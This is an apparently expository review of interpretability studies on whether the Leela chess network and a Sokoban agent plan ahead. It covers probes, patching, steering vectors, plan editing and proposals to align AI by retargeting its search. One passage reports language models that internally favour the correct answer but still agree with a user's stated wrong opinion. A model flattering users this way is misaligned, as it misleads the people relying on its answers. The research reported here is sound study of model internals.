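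This test used only puzzles whose best line is longer than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. The mate on h4 is too short to be included. These heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as detecting which pieces attack each other now, but that would not explain why the damage depends on a square the piece has not reached yet.

### Reading the third move from the network

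Patching shows that a square's activations matter without showing what they encode. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the third move. They gave it the same form as the calculation in an attention head, because L12H12 already seemed to pick out the right square. If *h*ₜ is the column at the first move's target square and *h*ᵧ is the column at some other square *y*, the probe computes

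score(*y*) = (*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*ₜ)

*U* and *V* are learned matrices that each compress a column from 768 numbers to 32. The probe then turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece moves from.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third move's target square peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes on an untrained copy of the network reached 15%. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so even an untrained network carries some useful information about the board, but far too little to find the move reliably.

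The choice of puzzles makes the probe's task easier. Leela solves every puzzle in the set and the replies are mostly forced, so there is usually one clear third move to find. An untrained network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A stricter baseline would be a trained network that handles ordinary threats but can't solve these puzzles, such as the weak network that Jenner and colleagues used as a filter. Without that comparison, some of the probe's 92% accuracy could reflect general patterns in where pieces tend to go. This weakens the probe as evidence on its own, but the patching and attention-head results point to the same squares.

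Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the original network, with game histories, using 23,601 puzzles that it solved. They found the same patterns, and their probe reached 90%. The retraining that removed the game histories therefore can't have produced the effects. However, they built on Jenner and colleagues' code, so an error in the shared design could affect both studies.

### Longer lines and different kinds of position

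Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead only as far as the third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their tests to the fifth and seventh moves and split the puzzles by type.

Cruz labels a puzzle by where its moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

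The fifth move often matters a good deal. How much depends on the last three moves of the line:

- In 11223 puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that the player has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect.
- In 11234 puzzles, the last three moves all land on different squares, and the effect is moderate.
- In 11233 puzzles, the player's fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved, and there is hardly any effect.

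Cruz found the same order for the third move, and roughly the same for the seventh. The head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move's square, and in 11223 puzzles it carries it to the squares of both the first and third moves. This suggests that the network has learned a step it can use at different points in a line, instead of a separate rule for each depth. A head applies the same weights to all 64 squares at once, so it can handle several steps of a line in parallel. This is a response to Vendrov's objection that a transformer can't call one stored procedure repeatedly within a pass. Cruz also lists puzzle types, such as 12334, that don't fit the pattern.

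The evidence for seven moves is much weaker. A probe for the seventh move's square did only slightly better than one on an untrained network, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz had to relax the difficulty filter to get about 2,200 puzzles of this length. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, is probably near the limit of the network's lookahead.

Patching the squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect in any puzzle type where they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Yet probes could identify the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although the opponent's fourth move was harder to identify than the player's fifth. So the network has information about the opponent's replies, but neither study shows how it uses that information.

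Different heads also matter in different positions. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. Patching its output in 112 puzzles lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average. Another head, L12H17, carries information back in longer lines and matters more when there is no mate. This specialisation fits Shah's expectation that a capable network will rely on mechanisms tuned closely to its training. But the network also repeats one step at several depths, which is some evidence for more general mechanisms.

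### Does it compare different lines?

The evidence so far concerns a single best line of moves. Search, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, requires considering more than one line, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this.

Cruz did this using puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after either one. The player's moves in the two lines also had to use different squares, and the better line could not end in mate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and the other conditions.

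Cruz patched the square of the third move in one of the two lines, using altered positions that worsened both lines. This often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, whichever line was patched. L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

The test shows that the network can represent two lines at once and that the later moves in each affect its choice. It is less clear whether the network compares the lines internally. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. Two separate calculations combined only at the output would therefore produce the same result. One could fairly call that a simple search, since two continuations affect two scores and the network favours the move with the higher score. But Cruz did not show that the network predicts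 how good each final position would be, which Taufeeque and colleagues' definition also requires. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each of the four types in the main results.

### How much the evidence supports

The puzzles are an unusual sample of chess, and Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela solved. Their result isn't circular, because Leela could have solved the puzzles without the third move's square being especially important, and the researchers did not adjust the filters to improve their results. But this sample can't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues say it may not do so in every position, and Cruz also worked only with puzzles.

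Sacrifices skew the averages more. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately and found mostly the same patterns, but weaker. The exception was L12H12, where cutting the other 4,095 weights did more damage than cutting the one weight between the future square and the present one. Cruz's separate results for 123 puzzles agree, since no single head has a strong effect there. L12H12 therefore matters largely in sacrifices. When the opponent doesn't capture the piece, information about the third move must reach the decision by some other route, which neither study has traced.

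Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether the network really plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching. Suppose it had learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good when it opens the h-file and a rook can reach that file. Such a pattern would involve h4, so patching h4 would do damage and a probe might find the rook move there. The piece-movement heads are evidence against a single memorised pattern of this kind, because they suggest that the network works out separately what the piece would do from its new square. The reuse of the same step later in the line is also evidence against it. But a pattern that makes the choice of the knight move depend on the future rook move already counts as look-ahead, so the disagreement is mostly about how general the network's patterns are.

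A full description of Leela's algorithm would answer this question, but none exists. Brinkmann and colleagues could explain what each layer of their tree-climbing network does. For Leela, researchers know some of the board squares and attention heads involved, but not how the network chooses which lines to follow or when to stop. In 2026, Monroe and colleagues still listed planning among the things that need deeper analysis in networks of this design.

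Cruz, like Jenner and colleagues, damaged information about future moves and found that the correct move lost probability. They did not write a *different* third move into the network and check whether it then chose a first move to match. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires something close to this, because changing the network's state has to change its later actions in the predicted way. Leela also keeps no state from one turn to the next, so once the pawn has taken the knight, the network has to find the rook move again from the new board.

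### Future moves without a stored goal

These experiments located moves inside the network. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz looked for, or found, a part that stores the goal of winning. Training put little pressure on the network to keep such a goal in one replaceable place, because the aim was the same in every game. Its preference for lines that end in mate could be spread through all 15 layers, in the same heads and weights that find those lines. Shah described this situation, in which every shortcut that suits the one permanent goal is worth keeping.

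The policy head doesn't use the value head's output, although the value head may look like a stored goal because it predicts wins and losses. The two heads read the same final columns separately, so if an engineer rewired the value head to output a win wherever it now outputs a loss, the policy network would still rank moves the same way.

In the complete Leela program, the same edit would have a large effect because the predictions enter the search through *Q*. The search would start to favour lines that the old value head had scored as losses. But *P* would still direct the early visits to moves that are good for winning, which would partly counteract the edit.

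## Why does the chess network sometimes find the winning move and play another?

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same tests on puzzles that it gets wrong and found that look-ahead often works there too. In thousands of these puzzles, the winning move ranks first partway through the network, but another move ranks first by the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues first posted the work in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and the current version dates from November 2026.

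### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy head, which normally reads only the last layer, to earlier layers to see which move Leela would play if the computation ended there. This method, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. It can work because each layer adds its output to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so the policy head can often decode earlier activations too.

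Leela needs a modified version of the method because each of its layers also rescales the sum. To read layer *k*, Sandmann and colleagues zeroed everything that later layers would add but kept those layers' rescaling steps. They did not train a new decoder. Some versions of the method train one to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide any disagreement between the middle layers and the final ones.

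The readings can still mislead because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a middle layer may organise information in a different format from the one the output stage uses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that this makes the logit lens hard to trust in the early layers of language models. Sandmann and colleagues checked their version of the lens by having the policies read from each layer play chess in a tournament. The policy read from the raw input was rated 351, layer 5 was rated 993, layer 10 was rated 1082, layer 13 was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268. Layers are numbered from 0, and layer 13 is the second to last. Garbled readings would not improve this steadily, although poor decoding may explain some of the weak play in the early layers.

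### Solutions that lose their place

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can capture a piece on f1 with the queen and force checkmate. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind, according to the chess program Stockfish. The two moves had these probabilities:

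| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The late layers usually improve Leela's play, as the tournament shows. In another puzzle, they raised the probability of a winning bishop sacrifice from 23% at layer 11 to 93% in the final output.

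For their main tests, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with lines of at least three moves, using the same kind of difficulty filter as for solved puzzles. In each puzzle, Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves. Leela can therefore play the rest of the winning line if somebody makes the first move for it.

The definition of "forgotten" is fairly loose, because a correct move may rank first in an early layer for a shallow reason. In the example, the queen capture already has 46% after layer 0, probably too early for look-ahead to have contributed much. The clearest cases are the 3,781 puzzles (44%) in which the correct move still ranks first at layer 13, after the attention head L12H12 has carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's.

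### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on 5,597 forgotten puzzles that had suitable altered positions. As in solved puzzles, patching the squares of future moves did more damage than patching other squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, which was the case in 85.9% of the puzzles.

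Setting the same attention entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, about what Jenner and colleagues found in solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this entry had a larger effect than the head's other 4,095 entries combined. In the queen example, setting it to zero cut the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

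Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the positions.

These tests show that information about the winning line is present and affects the correct move's probability. It is harder to show that look-ahead put the correct move first. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the entries in L12H12 and its backup, L13H3, the correct move lost first place in only 32.2% of the 3,781 clearest cases. Look-ahead may have been decisive in a larger share, because the information can travel by other routes. But for most of these puzzles, a rule of thumb might have been enough to put the move first.

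### A late preference for safe play

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that at some point the player has less material than at the start. This is weak evidence by itself, because sacrifices are also common in the hard puzzles that Leela solves. The moves Leela plays instead of the solutions are more informative. The correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, but Leela plays a quiet move in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles.

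Leela's value head, which predicts the result of the game, is much better than the policy head at identifying the winning moves. When Sandmann and colleagues used it to compare the positions that different moves lead to, it rated the one after the correct move best in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This requires running the network again on the new position. At the original position, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average rises to 75.6%. So the value head usually does not detect the win in the pass that selects Leela's move.

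To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affect the safety of the position. They used scoring terms that people had written for Stockfish 8, an older version of the program. For a term *c*, such as the safety of the player's own king, let Δ*c*ₘ be the change that move *m* causes, and let π_ℓ(*m*) be the probability that layer ℓ gives to that move. The layer's preference is the average change:

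Δ*c*_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(*m*) · Δ*c*ₘ

Suppose one move raises king safety by 20 points and another lowers it by 40. If a layer gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, its preference for king safety is 14 − 12 = 2. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, the preference rises to 18 − 4 = 14.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers mostly favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onward, the preference shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The shift is general, since these were ordinary positions rather than puzzles. This measurement alone doesn't show that the shift causes the network to abandon winning moves it has found in puzzles.

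### Steering against caution

To test for a causal effect, Sandmann and colleagues built steering vectors that make the network more or less cautious. For each safety term and layer, they calculated how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the full network's preference for the term. They averaged the result over all 64 squares of 10,000 game positions, none from puzzles, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction *v* of 768 numbers. They then added α · *n* · *v* to the activations on every square, where α is the strength, as before, and *n* is the average length of the activations in that layer. A negative α weakens the preference.

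The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats. This is a strong intervention, since the added vector is half as long as a typical column of activations. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this setting raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength using half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, over 200 random splits. Steering in random directions helped much less.

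With this setting, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, it solved 71.7%. Leela had failed every puzzle in that collection before, so the 71.7% can't show how often steering makes it fail puzzles it would otherwise solve.

The vector also helps when there was no override to remove. In the general set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those in which no layer had ranked the correct move first. (These figures imply that about 450 of Leela's 1,144 original failures were forgotten puzzles.) Puzzles reward bold moves, so making the network bolder should help with many of them, whatever caused the original mistake.

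Steering at an early layer gives better evidence of an override. When Sandmann and colleagues increased the emphasis on exposing the opponent's king at layer 2, the network recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The correct move's probability barely changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. The steering had therefore mostly weakened the final layer's override of the correct move, without producing a stronger solution in earlier layers.

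The steering vectors might work only by making captures and checks more likely, whether or not those moves are risky. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms more closely tied to such moves tended to steer better. But three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than expected from this link. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better than expected and helped only in the last layers.

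The evidence supports a late preference for safe play as a major cause, but it doesn't show which weights produce that preference, and nobody has traced the mechanism that lowers the correct move's rank. Stockfish's terms are human-made and measure only the position one move later, while Leela may represent safety differently. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues did their causal experiments on only one network.

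### What training would have asked for

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's policy network misses these sacrifices because the search it learns to match misses them too. They ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate Leela's training data. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move got the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The training objective would therefore have rewarded the network for choosing the solution.

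However, these exact positions probably never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where the safe move is wrong. Shah expected this kind of closely tuned mechanism. The preference also partly resembles a shard, but it is probably a habit that usually helps Leela win, not a rival goal.

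The complete Leela program can correct the mistake by searching. Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal program with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13. On the forgotten puzzles, they played the correct move this often:

| Search limit (positions) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal program | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Using layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

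The zero is true by definition, since forgotten puzzles are the ones the final policy gets wrong. Of the puzzles the final policy solves, the layer-13 version solved only 76.7% without search, but 98.6% with search limited to eight positions. The last layer therefore helps mainly when there is little or no search.

### Redirecting a plan that may not decide the move

A network that acts without such a search can't correct an override. Some language models show a similar pattern. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes models that miscount characters even though probes can read the right count from their activations. A few late components lower the probability of the right answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined models' answers after a user had stated a wrong opinion. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the preference for the correct answer peaked before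 the last layer, at roughly twice its final strength. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was strongest at the last layer, so late overrides don't occur in every model.

The forgotten puzzles are a warning to anyone who hopes to control an agent through its planning. A probe may correctly decode the winning line from Leela's activations even though Leela plays another move. The decoded line then fails the prediction half of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, because it does not match what the agent does. An experimenter who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it controlled the move would predict the wrong behaviour.

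The proposal to align an AI by retargeting its search faces the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer could change Leela's look-ahead so that it searched for stalemate instead of checkmate. Many of the new plans might require giving up pieces, and the late layers could still lower the probability of those moves, so the engineer would probably have to change the late layers' preference for safety as well. The steering experiment shows that this is possible to some extent, but it also causes new mistakes in positions where caution was right. Nobody has tried to retarget Leela's look-ahead in this way, partly because nobody has found a replaceable goal in Leela.

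## How do we know that a Sokoban agent trained only by reward makes plans?

Leela learned by matching the results of a search, so its look-ahead could be an imitation of an algorithm people wrote. An agent that learns Sokoban from reward alone has no search to imitate. Some of these agents also carry their memory from one move to the next, so a plan can last for a whole level. This let researchers write a different plan into the network and check whether the agent carried it out, which nobody had done with Leela.

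### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In the usual version of Sokoban, the player moves around an 8 by 8 area with walls, four boxes and four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out. One careless push can make a level unsolvable while the player still has many moves available.

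The agent earns one point for pushing a box onto a target, loses one for pushing it off, and earns 10 for completing the level. It also gets a small penalty for every step. These rewards can lead a short-sighted agent to fill the nearest target first, even when that box will block the way to the others. A good player therefore has to work out much of the solution before the first push.

### A network without a planner

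In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether a model-free agent could learn to plan. The design that worked best across their tasks was the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent layer that learns what to keep in its memory and what to overwrite. In a ConvLSTM, every square of the board has its own memory, which the layer updates using information from that square and its immediate neighbours.

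The standard version stacks three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If *s*ₜ₋₁ is the network's memory after the previous move, *i*ₜ is the encoded board and *f* is one run through the stack, the new memory is

*s*ₜ = *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ), *i*ₜ)

The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence for every move. Information passes between neighbouring squares one layer at a time, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. A final block turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The version Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

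A high score alone is weak evidence of planning, because it doesn't show how a network reached it. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a learned model of its environment, solved 84%, and a network whose structure mirrors a classic planning algorithm solved 56%. But a ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between moves, nearly matched the DRC at 96%.

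### What extra time does

Guez and colleagues argued that planning should be judged by its effects, whatever the mechanism. A planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. To test the last of these, they held the agent still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level, so that it saw the same board repeatedly and could only update its memory. On medium-difficulty levels, the DRC's success rate rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

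Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this with their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. The gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, which suggests that it often failed by filling a convenient target and blocking another.

Bush and colleagues designed levels around this mistake. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. Another target is in the entrance, with a second box right beside it. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target earns an immediate point but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long.

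A search that moves along the corridor would produce this pattern, because a longer corridor takes longer to trace. But a network could also need extra time because its memory takes a few steps to settle on an unfamiliar board. To tell these explanations apart, researchers had to look for the plan itself.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store a Sokoban plan as information about individual squares. The probes for the boxes' routes read where the agent will push a box off a square. The team also trained probes for the agent's own route, which read whether the agent will step onto a square again and from which direction.

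Each probe has just 160 parameters and predicts one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never) from only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. For the boxes' routes, the second layer's probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For the agent's own route, the same layer's probes scored between 0.82 and 0.83.

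A single square's raw contents make a very weak baseline, so a fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe the surrounding 3 by 3 patch. The baseline then scored about 0.4 for each box direction, and the activation probes scored between 0.92 and 0.94. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly improved the activation probes, so the network seems to store information about a square at that square.

Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves to carry out in order, such as "left, left, up". They trained larger probes, with 10,240 parameters and access to the whole board, to predict the agent's action one to 10 steps ahead. These did only slightly better than their baseline, which suggests that the plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

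When drawn on the board, the decoded arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes change as the network computes. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within two moves, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route while the agent was partway through a level, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some levels.

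These examples fit the requirement that the agent evaluate its plans, but the researchers built the levels by hand and picked which ones to show. Bush and colleagues also ran a broader test on 1,000 levels. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The plan steadily became a better predictor of what the agent and the boxes would later do. This explains why extra time helps, since the agent starts to move with a more accurate plan.

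The researchers then looked at when the plan appears in training. They saved a copy of the network every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five extra steps. The two measures rose together, as one would expect if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because many abilities improve together early in training.

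### Writing in a longer route

The strongest evidence comes from editing the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it takes the short path. In one such level, the long path begins with a step down, and the edit has two parts:

1. At every square on the short path, they add the probe's vector for "never" to the 32 activations, and repeat this at every move.
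2. At the first square of the long path, they add the vector for "down", until the agent steps onto that square.

They leave the rest of the long path alone, so the network has to fill it in. The edit succeeds only if the agent solves the whole level by the long path. They also built levels in which the agent can push a box to its target by a short or a long route, and made the same kind of edit with the box vectors. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. The success rates were as follows:

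| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of random vectors on the agent's path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the third layer, so some random vectors must have sent the agent the long way quite often. Disturbing the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The third-layer result for boxes is more convincing, because random vectors almost never produced the longer route in that case.

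Bush and colleagues also tried the edits without the "never" vectors. The edits worked less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. So much of the effect on the agent's path came from ruling out the short path, after which the network found the long one. This is still good evidence of planning, because the agent responded to false information about some squares by working out another complete solution.

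The edits in these experiments made the agent play worse, but Bush and colleagues also used edits to make it play better. They tested it on 200 levels in which a hasty push seals a corridor, and it solved none of them without extra thinking time. Adding a single arrow, either directing the agent into the corridor or directing the blocking box out of the way, could make it solve such levels without the extra time. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, for instance, the arrow for the box worked no better than a random vector.

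### A test on harder levels

The levels that Bush and colleagues built offer two clear solutions, so an edit only has to shift the agent's choice between them. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test with a different DRC that they had trained for two billion steps. They used levels that Guez and colleagues had classed as hard because an earlier DRC failed to solve any of them in 10 attempts each.

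Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box directions, which read all three layers, had an F1 score of 86.4%. It predicted at least 90% of the box pushes 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an ordinary level takes only 30 steps, so the network often has most of its solution long before it carries it out. But they left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming, so these figures apply to a fairly settled plan.

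Taufeeque and colleagues then changed the planned direction of a push and checked whether the agent followed the change. It did so in 49.3% of about 24,000 cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have jammed a box, for example by pushing it against a wall when the solution later required moving it away. To allow for this, they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious jam. The success rate by this measure was 82.5%.

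The first figure is a rather strict measure, because a good planner shouldn't follow an instruction that ruins the level. The second is lenient, because each edit gets three chances. Together they suggest that the stored directions strongly influence the agent's pushes but don't fully control them. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, the evidence for prediction is therefore stronger than the evidence for causality.

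Edits to the agent's own route succeeded far less often, 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% at best, although similar edits had worked almost every time for Bush and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the box directions take priority and that the agent relies on the notes about its own route mainly when the box directions allow more than one route. In a simple level with two equally good paths, they could steer the agent onto either one by editing those notes. The levels that Bush and colleagues built for this test gave the agent a similar choice. Bush and colleagues noticed that the decoded plans contained fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's own movements.

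### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. The shortest loop takes two steps, which lose the agent 0.2 points in their version of the game. Training also discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so those two steps reduce the value of later rewards by about 6%. Jamming a box loses the agent at least 11 points, 10 for the level and one for the box, so training will reinforce looping if it prevents enough bad pushes.

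Several results support the idea that the loops give the agent more time to compute. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed. At the start of a loop, the F1 score of the decoded plan averages 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels without one. The score rises by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them.

Better evidence comes from giving the agent time in another way. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the agent wait just before a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed exactly the same path as before for at least 30 steps. Finally, they trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still,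 the more often these agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same.

The agent may delay without having a notion of needing more time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop scored 31%, not far above the 13% it would get by always answering yes. The agent may instead have learned movements that leave the boxes alone while the plan is unsettled. In either case, training rewarded delay because the network's computation during the delay was useful, which is hard to explain if the agent is just a set of fixed reactions to the board.

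### Larger boards and other networks

If the network learned a general rule for planning, that rule should also work on larger boards. The ConvLSTM layers can process a board of any size, but the final block that chooses the action accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this block with probes that read the next action at every square and a simple formula that combined their outputs. They did not retrain the layers that hold the plan.

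The altered agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size. People made these levels, and some were hard for the researchers too. One large level needed 128 extra steps of thinking. The network had never seen such large boards in training, so even 64 solutions suggest that it applies a local rule it can repeat over greater distances. However, in a series of simple but long zigzag levels, it solved every one up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onward, however long it had to think.

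Hubinger and colleagues expected search to arise more easily in recurrent networks, so the ResNet, which has no memory between moves, is a useful comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters and got an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions, close to the result for the DRC. The probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy, so a network can form a long plan without memory between moves. But the ResNet must recompute its plan from each new board, so the plan doesn't improve as the level goes on, and the network gains nothing by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this plan as causal too, but the ResNet results they report come from probes, not interventions.

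Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks. They have preliminary results from Mini PacMan, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. In Guez and colleagues' version, each ghost has a 95% chance of moving at each step, so a plan isn't certain to work, as it can be in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because the board has the same layout as the network's memory and mistakes can be irreversible.

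### AI agents repeat the investigation

Du and Chung (2026) also used the Sokoban result to test AI agents as researchers. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether the network forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access and worked in groups of six in Station, a simulated research community where they could run experiments and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung had divided the main findings of the original study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, into 11 items, and they counted how many the agents rediscovered.

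Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11, or 75.8%. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. The Station agents did best at finding what the network represents and worse at changing its behaviour or explaining how it builds a plan. For instance, they did not discover that the plan grows from both the boxes and the targets.

This gives some support to the original result, because the agents had to choose their own probes and experiments. It isn't a full replication, because the agents were given the network and ran on models released in 2026, which may have had the 2025 paper in their training data. But the other systems used the same models and did badly, so memorization of the paper can't have been enough.

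### When the editing stops

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested what happens when they stop editing the plan. In an almost empty level, they used the box vectors to impose an indirect route for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter route to the target. They report that this happens in most cases where they impose a poor plan and then stop. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, had edited the short route at every move.

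This may have happened because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box currently stood, which could have left parts of the old plan in the notes on other squares. But the agent had already taken four steps along the dictated route, so its planning process, which the edits had not disabled, still had to find a way to continue from the new position.

This kind of steering therefore controls the agent's route only while the edits continue, much as Shah expected of edits to a search routine's subgoals. It doesn't change the agent's goal. Whether an edit could make the network plan for a different goal depends on how the network builds its plans from the boxes and targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces that process to individual channels.

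## What algorithm builds the Sokoban agent's plan, and where in it is the goal?

Probes can show a plan forming in the Sokoban agent's memory, but not how the network produces it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that mechanism in the weights of the DRC they had trained for their 2024 paper. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their account has gaps, but it explains how the network starts a route, extends it, abandons it at a dead end and chooses between two routes. It also locates the agent's goal fairly clearly, in more than one place.

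### Path channels

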